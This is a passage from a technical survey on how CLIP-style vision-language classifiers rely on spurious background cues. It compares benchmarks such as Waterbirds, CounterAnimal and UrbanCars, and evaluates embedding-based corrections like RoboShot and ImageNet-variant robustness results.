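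Describing a spurious cue in the training captions may not stop a classifier from relying on it. Wang and colleagues tested this on ColoredCOCO, a set of pictures with nine object classes, in which each class had its own background color in 80% of the training pictures. They fine-tuned CLIP with captions that named only the object, and again with captions that also named the color. When the colors changed at test time, neither version was noticeably more robust than ordinary fine-tuning with a new head. One possible reason is that a class description such as "a photo of a dog" doesn't specify the color, so the classifier still treats the usual color as evidence.

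In *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, Dai and Joshi (2024) found that CLIP's text embeddings associate animals with their usual habitats. They collected 800 to 1,000 pictures of each of several scenes and animals, none of which showed the thing named in the text. "A photo of a camel" was more similar to deserts without camels than to pastures without camels, and "a photo of a cow" showed the opposite pattern. They found similar associations between polar bears and glaciers, and between pandas and bamboo forests. For dogs, which live almost everywhere, they found no comparable difference between forests and deserts.

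### Erasing and swapping the background

On Waterbirds, a word's association with scenery changes the classifier's answers. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water.

Dai and Joshi went further and erased the backgrounds, using the bird outlines that come with the dataset. In all three CLIP architectures they tried, accuracy rose for waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. It fell for waterbirds on water, so the water had been helping the classifier identify those birds.

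They also edited the embeddings instead of the pictures. They computed an embedding of the scenery that the dataset's makers had pasted behind each bird, then removed that direction from the picture's embedding. The text head's worst-group accuracy rose from 35.7% to 55.5% with a vision transformer and from 36.1% to 75.2% with a ResNet, while average accuracy fell by about 3 and 5 points, respectively. The scenery also hurt a linear probe on the vision transformer, but less. The probe's worst-group accuracy was 72.3% with the original backgrounds and 91.1% with the backgrounds erased.

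In *Spurious Feature Eraser*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2024) chose pairs of animals that are hard for CLIP to separate, such as spiders and crabs, and used image generators to make new test pictures of each animal in the other's usual habitat. They classified the pictures with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 before and after masking the background with Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

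| Test | Full picture | Background masked |
|---|---|---|
| Spiders and crabs | 42.0% | 90.4% |
| Camels and deer | 66.4% | 87.2% |
| Waterbirds | 40.0% | 51.5% |

On the full pictures, the classifier mistook most spiders on beaches for crabs. The recovery to about 90% shows that the encoder represents the difference between the animals, but that the scenery had outweighed it. But Ma and colleagues designed these pictures to provoke the error, so the 42% figure can't be used to estimate how often it happens in ordinary photos.

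The Waterbirds row needs a different explanation, because almost half of the worst group was still misclassified after the background was removed. Imperfect masks may explain some of this error, but much of it probably comes from the vague word "waterbird" or a badly placed boundary between the two classes. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) had CLIP choose among bird species names, then grouped the answers into the two classes. With a larger CLIP model, their worst-group accuracy was 83.6% on the full pictures and 96.7% on exact cutouts of the birds.

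### CounterAnimal, a test built from CLIP's errors

Composite and generated pictures don't show how much the background matters in real photos. To find out, Wang and colleagues built the CounterAnimal benchmark from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations. They took animal names from the ImageNet classes and collected 300 to 800 recent photos of each animal. They then discarded unclear photos and labeled the backgrounds by hand.

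They then ran a single zero-shot classifier on the photos, a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on the public LAION-400M collection, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers. They kept the 45 animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they labeled photos with the highest-accuracy background "easy" and photos with the lowest-accuracy background "hard", which gave 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photos in total. The classifier recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% among trees.

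Every other CLIP model that Wang and colleagues tested also did worse on the hard photos, by 9 to 24 points, while models trained on ImageNet labels lost 8 to 20. With the same ViT-B/16 architecture, OpenAI's CLIP lost 16.5 points and the ImageNet model lost 10.0. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these cues.

The method of choosing photos affects this comparison because some backgrounds will look hard for the reference model by chance. The dataset has on average 159 easy and 132 hard photos per animal. If a classifier's true accuracy were 70% on both backgrounds, its measured accuracies in samples of this size would still differ by more than 5 points about 35% of the time. Picking the best and worst of several backgrounds makes such differences more likely. As expected, the reference model has the largest drop in accuracy from easy to hard photos, 30.2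 points. Models with the same architecture but different pretraining data lost 22 to 24 points, and larger models trained on LAION-400M lost 18 to 21.

Selecting by CLIP's errors also finds cues that mislead CLIP and misses those that mislead only ImageNet models. Wang and colleagues did this deliberately, and they argue that earlier robustness tests had the opposite bias because they were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. CounterAnimal is good evidence that CLIP and ImageNet models have partly different weaknesses, but a test selected this way can't show which have more.

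ImageNet models have another advantage here, since they trained on labeled examples of exactly these classes and start from higher accuracy on the easy photos. A fairer comparison pairs models that do about equally well on the easy photos. The table shows five such pairs from Wang and colleagues, with percent accuracy on the easy photos followed by the hard ones. DataComp-1B is a filtered collection of about a billion captioned web pictures.

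| CLIP model and pretraining data | Easy / hard | ImageNet-trained model | Easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.1 / 56.6 | VGG-11 | 73.4 / 56.1 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 73.1 / 52.2 | VGG-11 | 73.4 / 56.1 |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 80.4 / 64.2 | ViT-B/32 | 79.8 / 64.4 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4 / 70.3 | ViT-B/16 | 85.0 / 75.0 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3 / 79.9 | ConvNeXt-L | 89.1 / 81.5 |

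In two pairs the models are about equal on the hard photos, and in the others CLIP trails by roughly 2 to 5 points, so its disadvantage appears modest. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold when they use effective robustness. The choice of prompts may account for part of CLIP's disadvantage. The drop for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 shrank from 15.1 to 12.5 points when OpenAI's own prompts replaced "A photo of" and the class name.

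### How much of the drop comes from the background

The hard photos may also be hard for reasons unrelated to scenery. For example, a vulture is more likely to have its wings folded in a tree than in the sky.

Rubinstein and colleagues used a method called OCCAM to test whether scenery caused the drop on CounterAnimal. A segmentation model outlines the objects in a photo. OCCAM then paints everything outside one outline gray, crops the photo to that object and passes the result to CLIP. If scenery caused the whole drop, removing it should have closed the gap between the easy and hard photos. The gap shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, but it stayed at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on the filtered DFN-5B collection.

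Rubinstein and colleagues infer that the hard photos might be 8 to 10 points harder for reasons other than the scenery. The best ImageNet models lost about 8 points on the same photos, which would be consistent with the photos being harder for all models. The scenery still seems to explain a little under half of the drop for OpenAI's model. The method is only a diagnostic, because it uses the correct label to decide which outline contains the animal.

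Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, looked at individual errors instead. They grouped the patches of each photo into regions, blocked CLIP's attention to one region at a time and measured how far the similarity with the predicted class fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the most important regions lay mainly outside the animal. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the rate of background-driven errors was almost the same, at 6.23% and 7.26%. Whether these last two figures are shares of all photos or only of the errors, background-driven errors account for little more than 1 point of the 14.5-point difference.

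Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the errors to confusion between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, and say that changes in viewpoint and scale also matter. Scale probably doesn't explain what remained in OCCAM's test, because cropping enlarges every animal to fill the frame, though distant animals are still blurry when enlarged.

Their method probably undercounts the effect of scenery. Suppose CLIP classifies a polar bear on grass as a brown bear. The animal's shape is the main evidence for "brown bear", so the method would record a confusion between similar animals. But CLIP might have classified the same bear correctly on snow, because snow is strong evidence for "polar bear". In that case the absence of snow caused the error, and a map of what supports the wrong answer would not show this.

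Agarwal and colleagues built their own benchmark, COVAR, to test the effect of background. They took 50 ImageNet photos from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to put each object into 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen or a railway track. The accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 fell by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original photos, though some classes lost almost nothing and others more than 50 points. Editing can also damage the object, so the new setting may not explain the whole drop. But background-driven errors also rose, from 6.7% on CounterAnimal to 15.6% on COVAR.

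The background mattered more when the object was small. When Agarwal and colleagues shrank the objects, the accuracy of a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp fell from 62.2% to 32.6%, and its rate of background-driven errors rose from 15.7% to 30.2%. Wildlife cameras often photograph distant animals, so a zero-shot classifier may depend on scenery more in the field than in tests with large, centered animals.

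### Larger models and cleaner data

Developers could hope these cues will fade as image-text models improve. In a July 2026 study of 194 public models, Sarridis and colleagues measured how well model size and pretraining data size predict zero-shot results. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they tend neither to agree nor to disagree.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
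|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of pretraining data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Model size predicts almost nothing on UrbanCars, which has two spurious cues to CelebA's one. The correlation depends on how many cues mislead. It is 0.52 on pictures where both cues agree with the type of car and 0.16 where both conflict with it. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models get better at using context, which helps only when the context is right.

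Larger models also tend to be newer and trained on better data, so Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in the size of the image encoder. A larger encoder raised ImageNet accuracy in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 points on average. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell slightly more often than it rose, and on UrbanCars it fell by 4.2 points on average. Individual results on UrbanCars were erratic. Four CLIP models of increasing size, all trained on LAION-2B, had worst-group accuracies of 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%.

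Wang and colleagues had found the reverse on CounterAnimal. Larger CLIP models had smaller drops, from 20.0 points for a ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the largest model trained on LAION-2B, while more pretraining data did not reliably help. Several differences between the tests could explain the disagreement. CounterAnimal uses natural photos in which mainly the background varies, and a model that recognizes animals better can make up for an unhelpful background. UrbanCars uses composite images and asks models to distinguish "urban" from "country" cars, categories that have no sharp visual definition.

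The results on UrbanCars also depend heavily on the class names. Sarridis and colleagues used broad types such as "sedan" and "pickup", and models trained on OpenAI's data averaged 48.7% on the worst group. Rubinstein and colleagues used the names of specific car models and got 87.2% with OpenAI's ViT-L/14. Sarridis and colleagues repeated their analysis with 80 sentence templates and found a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.19 for model size and 0.49 for data size, but they seem to have changed only the sentence around the car type.

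Cleaner pretraining data looks more promising, but the evidence is mixed. Among datasets of about 2 billion samples, models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst group of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the difference to curation alone. But models trained on two other curated datasets of similar size, DFN-2B and MetaCLIP2-2.5B, averaged only 62.8% and 49.7%. Each average also covers a different mix of architectures.

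A better comparison is between CommonPool-1B, which is unfiltered, and DataComp-1B, which the same project filtered from the same kind of pool. Both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA the filtered data did far better, with 81.1% against 52.7%. The filter keeps pairs whose picture and caption match well according to an existing CLIP model. It can remove captions unrelated to the picture, but a mallard on a pond captioned "a mallard" will pass easily, so this kind of filtering does little to break the link between the bird and the water.

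### Multimodal chat models

Most of these measurements concern CLIP and similar models. A multimodal chat model, which feeds the output of an image encoder into a language model, can also classify a picture when a user asks which of several described classes fits it. Words still define the classes, but text embeddings no longer serve as the head, so the results for CLIP may not apply to chat models.

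Chat models fail on different pictures from CLIP-like and conventionally trained models. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) compared the three groups on ImageNet pictures with corrected labels, measuring each model's accuracy on every class and recording which pictures it got right. The chat models formed their own cluster and correlated only weakly with the other models on both measures. The classes on which CLIP fails are therefore a poor guide to where a chat model will fail.

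A model that makes different errors may still rely just as much on backgrounds. Chat models also learn from pictures in which certain objects and backgrounds usually appear together. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) identifies this as an important cause of hallucinated objects, which a model reports although they are absent from the picture. A classifier would make the corresponding error if it labeled a picture of an empty harbor "boat".

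Wang and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy for two early chat models, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA 1.5, by having them choose among 20 easily confused class names for each animal in CounterAnimal. LLaVA 1.5 got 40.1% of the easy photos and 30.1% of the hard ones right. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 got 86.4% and 72.1% with the same choices. LLaVA's accuracy fell by fewer points (10.0 against 14.3), but it lost a quarter of its correct answers, while CLIP lost only a sixth. On the log-odds scale used for effective robustness, LLaVA's drop is again the smaller one. Because the two models' accuracies on the easy photos were so different, the drops do not establish which model depends more on the background.

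ImageNet-D is a set of generated pictures that includes objects in unexpected places, such as plates in a swimming pool. Rubinstein and colleagues list LLaVA 1.5's accuracy on it as 73.3%, against 17.6% for the plain CLIP ViT-L/14. They took LLaVA's score from the paper that introduced the dataset, so the two models may not have been tested under the same conditions. Both LLaVA 1.5 and MiniGPT-4 date from 2023, and their scores are weak evidence about the far more capable chat models of late 2026.

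Researchers are also starting to use chat models to find such cues in other models. *SPELUNKA* (October 2026) searches for spurious correlations without requiring anyone to name the cue in advance, unlike the tests with birds and backgrounds. A multimodal model captions every picture in a collection, and a language model extracts the objects, descriptions and settings that each caption mentions. The method records these in a table and looks for spurious correlations between them and a chosen class description. But if the captioning model reports objects that usually accompany a scene but are missing from the picture, the table will contain the same kind of association that the method is meant to expose.

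## How the wording of a class causes errors and can correct them

Renaming a class from "crane" to "class 7" would not change the weights of a head trained on labels. A text head comes entirely from the class names, so a poorly chosen name can cause errors that no labeled photo would have caused. Words also allow a new kind of correction. A developer who suspects that scenery misleads the classifier can describe the scenery and remove the corresponding direction from the embeddings.

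### Double meanings and printed words

Dreyer and colleagues searched for errors in a CLIP ViT-B/16 text head on ImageNet, using the same kind of sparse autoencoder that exposed the red tint in the melanoma classifier. For each class name, they measured how much each component of the embedding usually adds to the similarity between the name and pictures of that class. They then looked at pictures of other classes that scored high for the name. If a component's contribution to those scores was more than three standard deviations above its mean, they flagged the component and inspected the pictures by hand.

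The 232 failure cases fall into four kinds. Some class names are ambiguous, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. A compound noun such as "Egyptian cat" can match pictures that fit only part of the name. Text visible in a picture can match the class name whatever the picture shows, probably because web captions often repeat words printed in the image. The remaining cases involved spurious visual cues like those discussed in the previous sections.

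Dreyer and colleagues then tested whether better prompts helped. They compared the short class name with the full ImageNet name, which adds synonyms or further description, and with an average over three sentence templates such as "an image of a" followed by the name. The table shows the change in the chance that a true example scores higher than a distractor, in percentage points with standard errors.

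| Kind of failure | Cases found | Templates | Full name | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words with two meanings | 76 | +2.0 ± 3.2 | +13.5 ± 2.8 | +15.1 ± 2.8 |
| Compound nouns | 78 | −0.1 ± 2.2 | +6.0 ± 2.0 | +5.5 ± 2.1 |
| Text visible in the picture | 21 | +6.3 ± 3.3 | +6.8 ± 3.8 | +11.7 ± 3.3 |
| Spurious visual cues | 57 | −0.2 ± 1.1 | −0.1 ± 1.1 | −0.5 ± 1.2 |

Full names helped most with double meanings. If the embedding of "crane" pointed halfway between two perpendicular directions, one for the bird and one for the machine, its cosine with each would be 0.71, and the head would score both meanings equally. Adding description moves the embedding toward the intended meaning. Templates helped only with text visible in the image, and Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt dilutes the effect of a short printed word. Neither change helped with spurious cues, because a fuller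 name for a bird still carries the bird's association with water.

The text heads did worse than linear classifiers on the same embeddings for both visible text and ambiguous names, and better only on spurious cues. The choice of test pictures affects these results. All the visible-text and ambiguous-name cases came from the search for a text head's errors, which favors the linear classifiers. Some of the spurious cues were known ImageNet artifacts, which may have favored the text heads because the linear classifiers had trained on ImageNet.

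### How much accuracy depends on the prompt

Zhang and Ré's CelebA score for a ViT-L/14 text head differs from that of Zhu and colleagues, probably mostly because of the prompts. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, got a worst-group accuracy of 74.3%, higher than either, with the descriptions "person with dark hair" and "person with blond hair". The dataset's name for the first class is "not blond". "Dark hair" describes that class only roughly, but a caption might mention dark hair. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, the scores range from 27.9% in Adila and colleagues to 47.0% in Zhu and colleagues. Some of this spread may come from different pretrained weights for the same architecture.

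Adila and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the wording. They replaced "a waterbird" and "a landbird" with four descriptions that also named the background, such as "waterbird with land background". This raised worst-group accuracy from 27.9% to 43.5% with ViT-B/32, but lowered it from 27.3% to 10.4% with ViT-L/14 and from 50.3% to 5.8% with ALIGN, another image-text model. ALIGN's average accuracy barely changed (72.0% and 72.5%), so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the drop.

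There is a simple reason why naming the background may not help. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, found that the text encoders of such models behave much like a "bag of words", in which the embedding of a phrase is close to the sum of the embeddings of its parts. Suppose this were exactly true, so that "waterbird with land background" had the embedding t(waterbird) + t(land). The best score for each class would then be

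t(class)·v + the larger of t(water)·v and t(land)·v.

The second term is the same for both classes, so it cancels. This leaves the original comparison between "waterbird" and "landbird", in which "waterbird" is still associated with water. Any change must come from how the encoder's actual output differs from this sum, which varies between models.

More specific class names seem to help more reliably. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rephrasing the template made little difference to one of the paper's methods, while finer-grained terms for the object consistently improved results for the worst group. This agrees with the high score Rubinstein and colleagues got on Waterbirds with species names. But to use species names, a developer has to know which species the pictures may contain.

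### Naming the cue and subtracting it

Arithmetic on the embeddings might make a classifier ignore a cue if adding the cue to the prompt doesn't. RoboShot, a method by Adila and colleagues, takes this approach in four steps, with no labeled pictures and no training.

1. Ask a language model for the spurious differences between the classes, and separately for the true visual ones. For birds, the answers might be "water background" and "land background", and "long beak" and "short beak".
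2. Embed each pair of phrases with the text encoder and take the normalized difference. This gives a harmful direction v from the first pair and a helpful direction u from the second. If there are several pairs, turn each set into perpendicular directions.
3. Remove the harmful direction from the picture's embedding x and normalize the result.
4. Strengthen the helpful direction, and classify the new embedding with the original class descriptions.

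The formulas for the last two steps are

x′ = x − [(x·v)/(v·v)] v and x″ = x′ + [(x′·u)/(u·u)] u.

Adila and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a landbird over water. The first coordinate represents scenery, with water positive, and the second represents the bird, with waterbird positive. The picture is x = (0.7, −0.3), "waterbird" is (0.4, 0.6) and "landbird" is (−0.4, −0.6). The score for "waterbird" is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10, and the score for "landbird" is −0.10, so the classifier wrongly labels the picture "waterbird".

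Suppose the phrases describe the scenery imperfectly and give v = (0.9, −0.1). Then x·v is 0.66, v·v is 0.82, and removal leaves x′ = (−0.024, −0.220), if we skip the normalization. The score for "waterbird" is −0.14, so the classifier labels the picture "landbird". Applying the helpful direction u = (0.1, −0.9) then moves the picture to about (−0.001, −0.434), and the score for "waterbird" drops to −0.26.

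The same removal makes the classification of easy pictures less certain. A waterbird on water at (0.7, 0.3) scores 0.46 before the removal and 0.24 after it, because the scenery had provided about half of the evidence for the right answer.

RoboShot edits the picture's embedding, but we can also think of it as a change to the head. For a harmful direction of length 1 and a class embedding t,

[x − (x·v)v]·t = x·[t − (v·t)v].

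Removing scenery from the picture therefore has the same effect on the scores as removing it from the class description. The strengthening step can also be applied to the head instead of the picture, and normalizing a picture's embedding scales all its class scores equally. The result is still one linear head on a frozen encoder. A linear probe could in principle learn the same weights, but RoboShot gets them from additional words.

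Subtracting the scenery makes sense only if an image's embedding is roughly the sum of the embeddings of its object and its scenery. Zaazou and Thomas tested this on 300,000 images made by pasting an object onto a background. They compared each composite's embedding with the sum of the embeddings of its two parts. With ViT-B/16 encoders, the average cosine was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer image-text model, against 0.72 to 0.75 for networks trained on ImageNet labels. Part of this similarity would appear even for unrelated images, because these models' image embeddings all lie in a narrow cone. An average cosine of 0.82 corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees, so subtracting the scenery is only an approximation.

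### Gains on rare groups and losses on common ones

The table gives Adila and colleagues' results on two datasets, with worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy. AltCLIP is a CLIP model with a different text encoder.

| Model | Waterbirds, zero-shot | Waterbirds, RoboShot | CelebA, zero-shot | CelebA, RoboShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9 / 80.7 | 54.4 / 82.0 | 72.7 / 80.1 | 80.5 / 84.8 |
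| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3 / 88.7 | 45.2 / 79.9 | 74.3 / 80.6 | 82.6 / 85.5 |
| ALIGN | 50.3 / 72.0 | 41.0 / 50.9 | 77.2 / 81.8 | 83.4 / 86.3 |
| AltCLIP | 35.8 / 90.1 | 54.8 / 78.5 | 79.7 / 82.3 | 77.2 / 86.0 |

Worst-group accuracy rose in six of the eight cases. Average accuracy also rose on CelebA, but on Waterbirds it fell for three of the four models. We can estimate the loss of accuracy in the other Waterbirds groups from the group sizes. The worst group has 642 of the 5,794 test pictures. With ViT-L/14, an 18-point gain on those pictures alone would raise the average by 2 points, but the average fell by 8.8. Accuracy on the other three groups combined must therefore have fallen by at least 12 points. For AltCLIP, the same calculation gives 15 points.

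Some loss on common groups is unavoidable. In the earlier two-feature case, removing the background entirely lowers a text head's accuracy from 93% to 84% on matching pictures and raises it from 69% to 84% on misleading ones. If half of the pictures match, as in the Waterbirds test set, average accuracy should still rise, from 81% to 84%. A large fall in the average suggests that the projection did more than remove the background. It may also have removed evidence about the bird or moved the boundary between the classes.

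Adila and colleagues found the same trade-off in the scores of individual groups. Removal increased the margin of correct over incorrect answers for birds on unusual backgrounds and reduced it for birds on typical ones. Strengthening the helpful direction did little on Waterbirds but helped considerably on CelebA, perhaps because hair color is easier to describe than the difference between two broad groups of birds.

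The newer tests by Zaazou and Thomas found smaller gains. RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 51.3% to 58.0% with CLIP ViT-B/16 and from 50.9% to 54.8% with SigLIP 2. They also tested both models on classifying people as men or women against stereotypical backgrounds, such as women in kitchens. The gains there were 4.2 and 2.8 points. Average accuracy rose slightly in all four tests, but the correction left a large part of the problem in place.

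### The choice of words for the cue

Small errors in the harmful direction can matter a good deal. Adila and colleagues model it as a vector with strength γ on the true cue, plus random errors with variance σ² on each of the other k − 1 concepts in the embedding. When there is only one cue to remove, the expected share of it that survives is at most

(k − 1)σ² / [γ² + (k − 1)σ²].

With γ = 1 and σ = 0.1, this bound is 2% if the embedding holds three concepts and 50% if it holds 101, because errors that are negligible for each concept add up over many.

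When Adila and colleagues used only "land" and "water" to define the cue on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose only slightly, from 29.6% to 31.5%. They then asked a language model for an exhaustive list of things related to each word and averaged each list's embeddings, so that incidental associations would partly cancel. This raised worst-group accuracy to 55.1%, although average accuracy fell from 86.6% to 78.8%.

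The choice of language model matters too. With ViT-B/32, Adila and colleagues replaced ChatGPT with Flan-T5, GPT-2 and LLaMA and ran each on four datasets. They conclude that RoboShot still beats the plain zero-shot classifier with these weaker models, but it improved worst-group accuracy in only six of the twelve cases and lowered it in five. On Waterbirds, all three models improved on the plain classifier's 27.9%, though none came close to the 54.4% reached with ChatGPT. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, all three did worse than no correction. These results show that bad suggestions can do harm, though current language models would presumably give better lists.

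### Shifting embeddings and switching off components

RoboShot applies the same projection to every picture. TIE, a method from 2025, instead shifts each picture along the direction of a text description of its background. Pictures with water backgrounds all move by one amount and pictures with land backgrounds by another, so the shift preserves the differences between pictures with the same background. It adds a constant to each class score, which in effect sets a separate boundary between waterbirds and landbirds for each background.

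TIE requires the background of every test picture as an input. A variant, TIE*, uses CLIP to infer the background by comparing the picture with descriptions of the two backgrounds. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested both against their own method, DAT, and its variant DAT*. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent.

| Method | Labels it needs | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 |
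|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None | 41.4 | 31.9 | 35.4 |
| TIE* | None | 61.2 | 61.6 | 34.1 |
| TIE | Background of each test picture | 71.4 | 78.8 | 53.0 |
| DAT* | Class of the reference pictures | 64.0 | 79.8 | 63.7 |
| DAT | Class and background of the reference pictures | 75.1 | 83.3 | 75.1 |

TIE*, which guesses the background, scored 10 to 19 points lower than TIE, which is given it. With ResNet-50, this drop erased the whole benefit of the method. With ViT-L/14, TIE* also lowered average accuracy from 83.7% to 79.0%.

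DAT did best with all three encoders, but its scores are weak evidence for what words can do. It measures a picture's similarity to four descriptions, each combining a bird with a background, and divides each similarity by D^λ, where D measures how isolated the picture is among reference pictures of that group. On Waterbirds, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues set λ to 10 and took 56 reference pictures per group from the training set, which contains only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land. If D is 1.1 for one group and 1.0 for another, the first similarity is divided by 2.6 and the second is unchanged. The similarities themselves usually differ by a much smaller factor. In the gull example at the start, they were 0.27 and 0.24. So the labeled reference pictures probably decide most cases, much as in a nearest-neighbor classifier. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues consider DAT zero-shot because it updates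 no model parameters. In the terms used here, it combines a text head with a head learned from 224 labeled pictures. DAT* infers the backgrounds of its reference pictures but still uses their class labels.

In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) intervened earlier, inside the image encoder. The final embedding of a vision transformer is a sum of contributions from its parts, mainly attention heads and small networks called MLPs. To find the parts that represent location, they embedded words such as "beach", "forest" and "marsh", then scored each part by how closely its contribution tracked the whole embedding within the space those words span. They selected the ten parts that scored high for location but not for birds and replaced the contribution of each with its average over the Waterbirds pictures.

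For CLIP, worst-group accuracy rose from 50.7% to 74.4%, and the average over groups rose from 72.7% to 79.0%. Worst-group accuracy also rose by 1 to 11 points for five other vision encoders. If the average weights the four groups equally, almost all of the rise in CLIP's average came from its worst group, and the other three together stayed about level. This is a better trade-off than RoboShot's with ViT-L/14, though the comparison isn't exact because Balasubramanian and colleagues rebuilt the dataset without backgrounds that already contained birds, which makes the task cleaner. Their method also needs unlabeled pictures from the task to compute the averages it uses.

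### Cues that overlap with the class, and cues nobody names

All the corrections that rely on words alone assume that the cue and the class have different directions in the embedding. This assumption failed for ALIGN on Waterbirds, where RoboShot lowered average accuracy from 72.0% to 50.9%. Adila and colleagues plotted the embeddings and found that ALIGN's text encoder had placed the harmful and helpful phrases too close together to distinguish, so removing the background also removed much of the bird. When they skipped the removal and only strengthened the helpful direction, worst-group accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50.3% without any correction. But a developer without labeled pictures could not have known which steps to skip.

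A projection can work even when the spurious cue and the class occupy the same part of the picture. In CelebA, hair color and gender belong to the same face but can have different directions in the embedding, and RoboShot improved accuracy on the worst group for three of four models. Zaazou and Thomas instead propose retraining the encoder on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, and they note that this could not work on CelebA because the spurious cue is part of the person.

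A person or a language model must also think of the cue. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested RoboShot on chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, where the task is to detect pneumonia and the patient's sex is the spurious cue. Worst-group accuracy fell from 44.8% to 32.8%, and average accuracy from 61.8% to 53.1%. The worst-group percentages are consistent with groups of only a few dozen images (44.83% is 13 out of 29), so chance may explain part of the difference. RoboShot also reduced worst-group accuracy from 18.1% to 10.9% on FMoW, a set of satellite images with 62 types of land use, where the cue is the world region. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues attribute such failures to unreliable suggestions from the language model, though they did not test this separately.

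The red tint in the melanoma photographs was harder to foresee than the water behind a waterbird, and Dreyer and colleagues found it only by examining what the trained head used. Even when the tint is known, a word may not be specific enough to correct the error, because subtracting the direction for "red" would also weaken the signal from the lesion's own redness, which is medically useful.

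## Robustness on variants of ImageNet, and whether language explains it

A test built around one known cue shows whether that cue misleads a classifier, but new pictures usually differ from old ones in many ways at once. Researchers measure the effect of these broader changes mostly with variants of ImageNet, which keep its classes but change the pictures. CLIP's reputation for robustness comes largely from these tests, as does most of the evidence about what causes that robustness.

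### Five test sets and the 2021 result

| Test set | Pictures |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photos, collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure |
| ImageNet-R | Art, patterns and other renditions of objects from 200 of the 1,000 classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes |
| ObjectNet | Photos of objects in varied positions, against varied backgrounds and from unusual viewpoints |
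| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photos that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet misclassifies |

Most classifiers trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a test set meant to reproduce the original. CLIP lost about 6 points. OpenAI reported that zero-shot CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet and closed up to 75% of the robustness gap on shifted data.

Some of CLIP's advantage came from the freedom to rename classes. Radford and colleagues used seven shifted test sets, two of which have broader classes than ImageNet. One of them, YouTube-BB, has a class "person", which ImageNet lacks, so an ImageNet classifier gets credit for a person only if it answers "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver". CLIP can use the word "person". Using each test set's own class names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few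 sets. This is a real benefit of defining classes in words, but it fixes a mismatch between class lists and doesn't help with unfamiliar pictures.

Radford and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on CLIP's frozen embeddings, using the ImageNet labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, while average accuracy on the seven shifted datasets fell slightly. When they varied the number of labels, the classifier trained on 16 labeled images per class was as accurate as the zero-shot one on ImageNet but less robust. These two classifiers share an encoder and have the same accuracy on ImageNet, so the difference in robustness must come from the head.

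### One encoder, three classifiers

Goyal and colleagues give a full set of figures for CLIP ViT-B/16. The OOD column is the mean over the five test sets above.

| Classifier | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 58.7% | 9.6 points |
| Linear probe | 79.9% | 57.2% | 22.7 points |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.4% | 54.8% | 26.6 points |

The zero-shot classifier has by far the smallest gap between ImageNet and OOD accuracy, mostly because it is less accurate on ImageNet. The probe's gap is 13.1 points larger, with 11.6 points coming from its higher ImageNet accuracy and 1.5 from its lower OOD accuracy. The fully fine-tuned model's gap is 17.0 points larger than the zero-shot gap, with 13.1 points coming from higher ImageNet accuracy and 3.9 from lower OOD accuracy.

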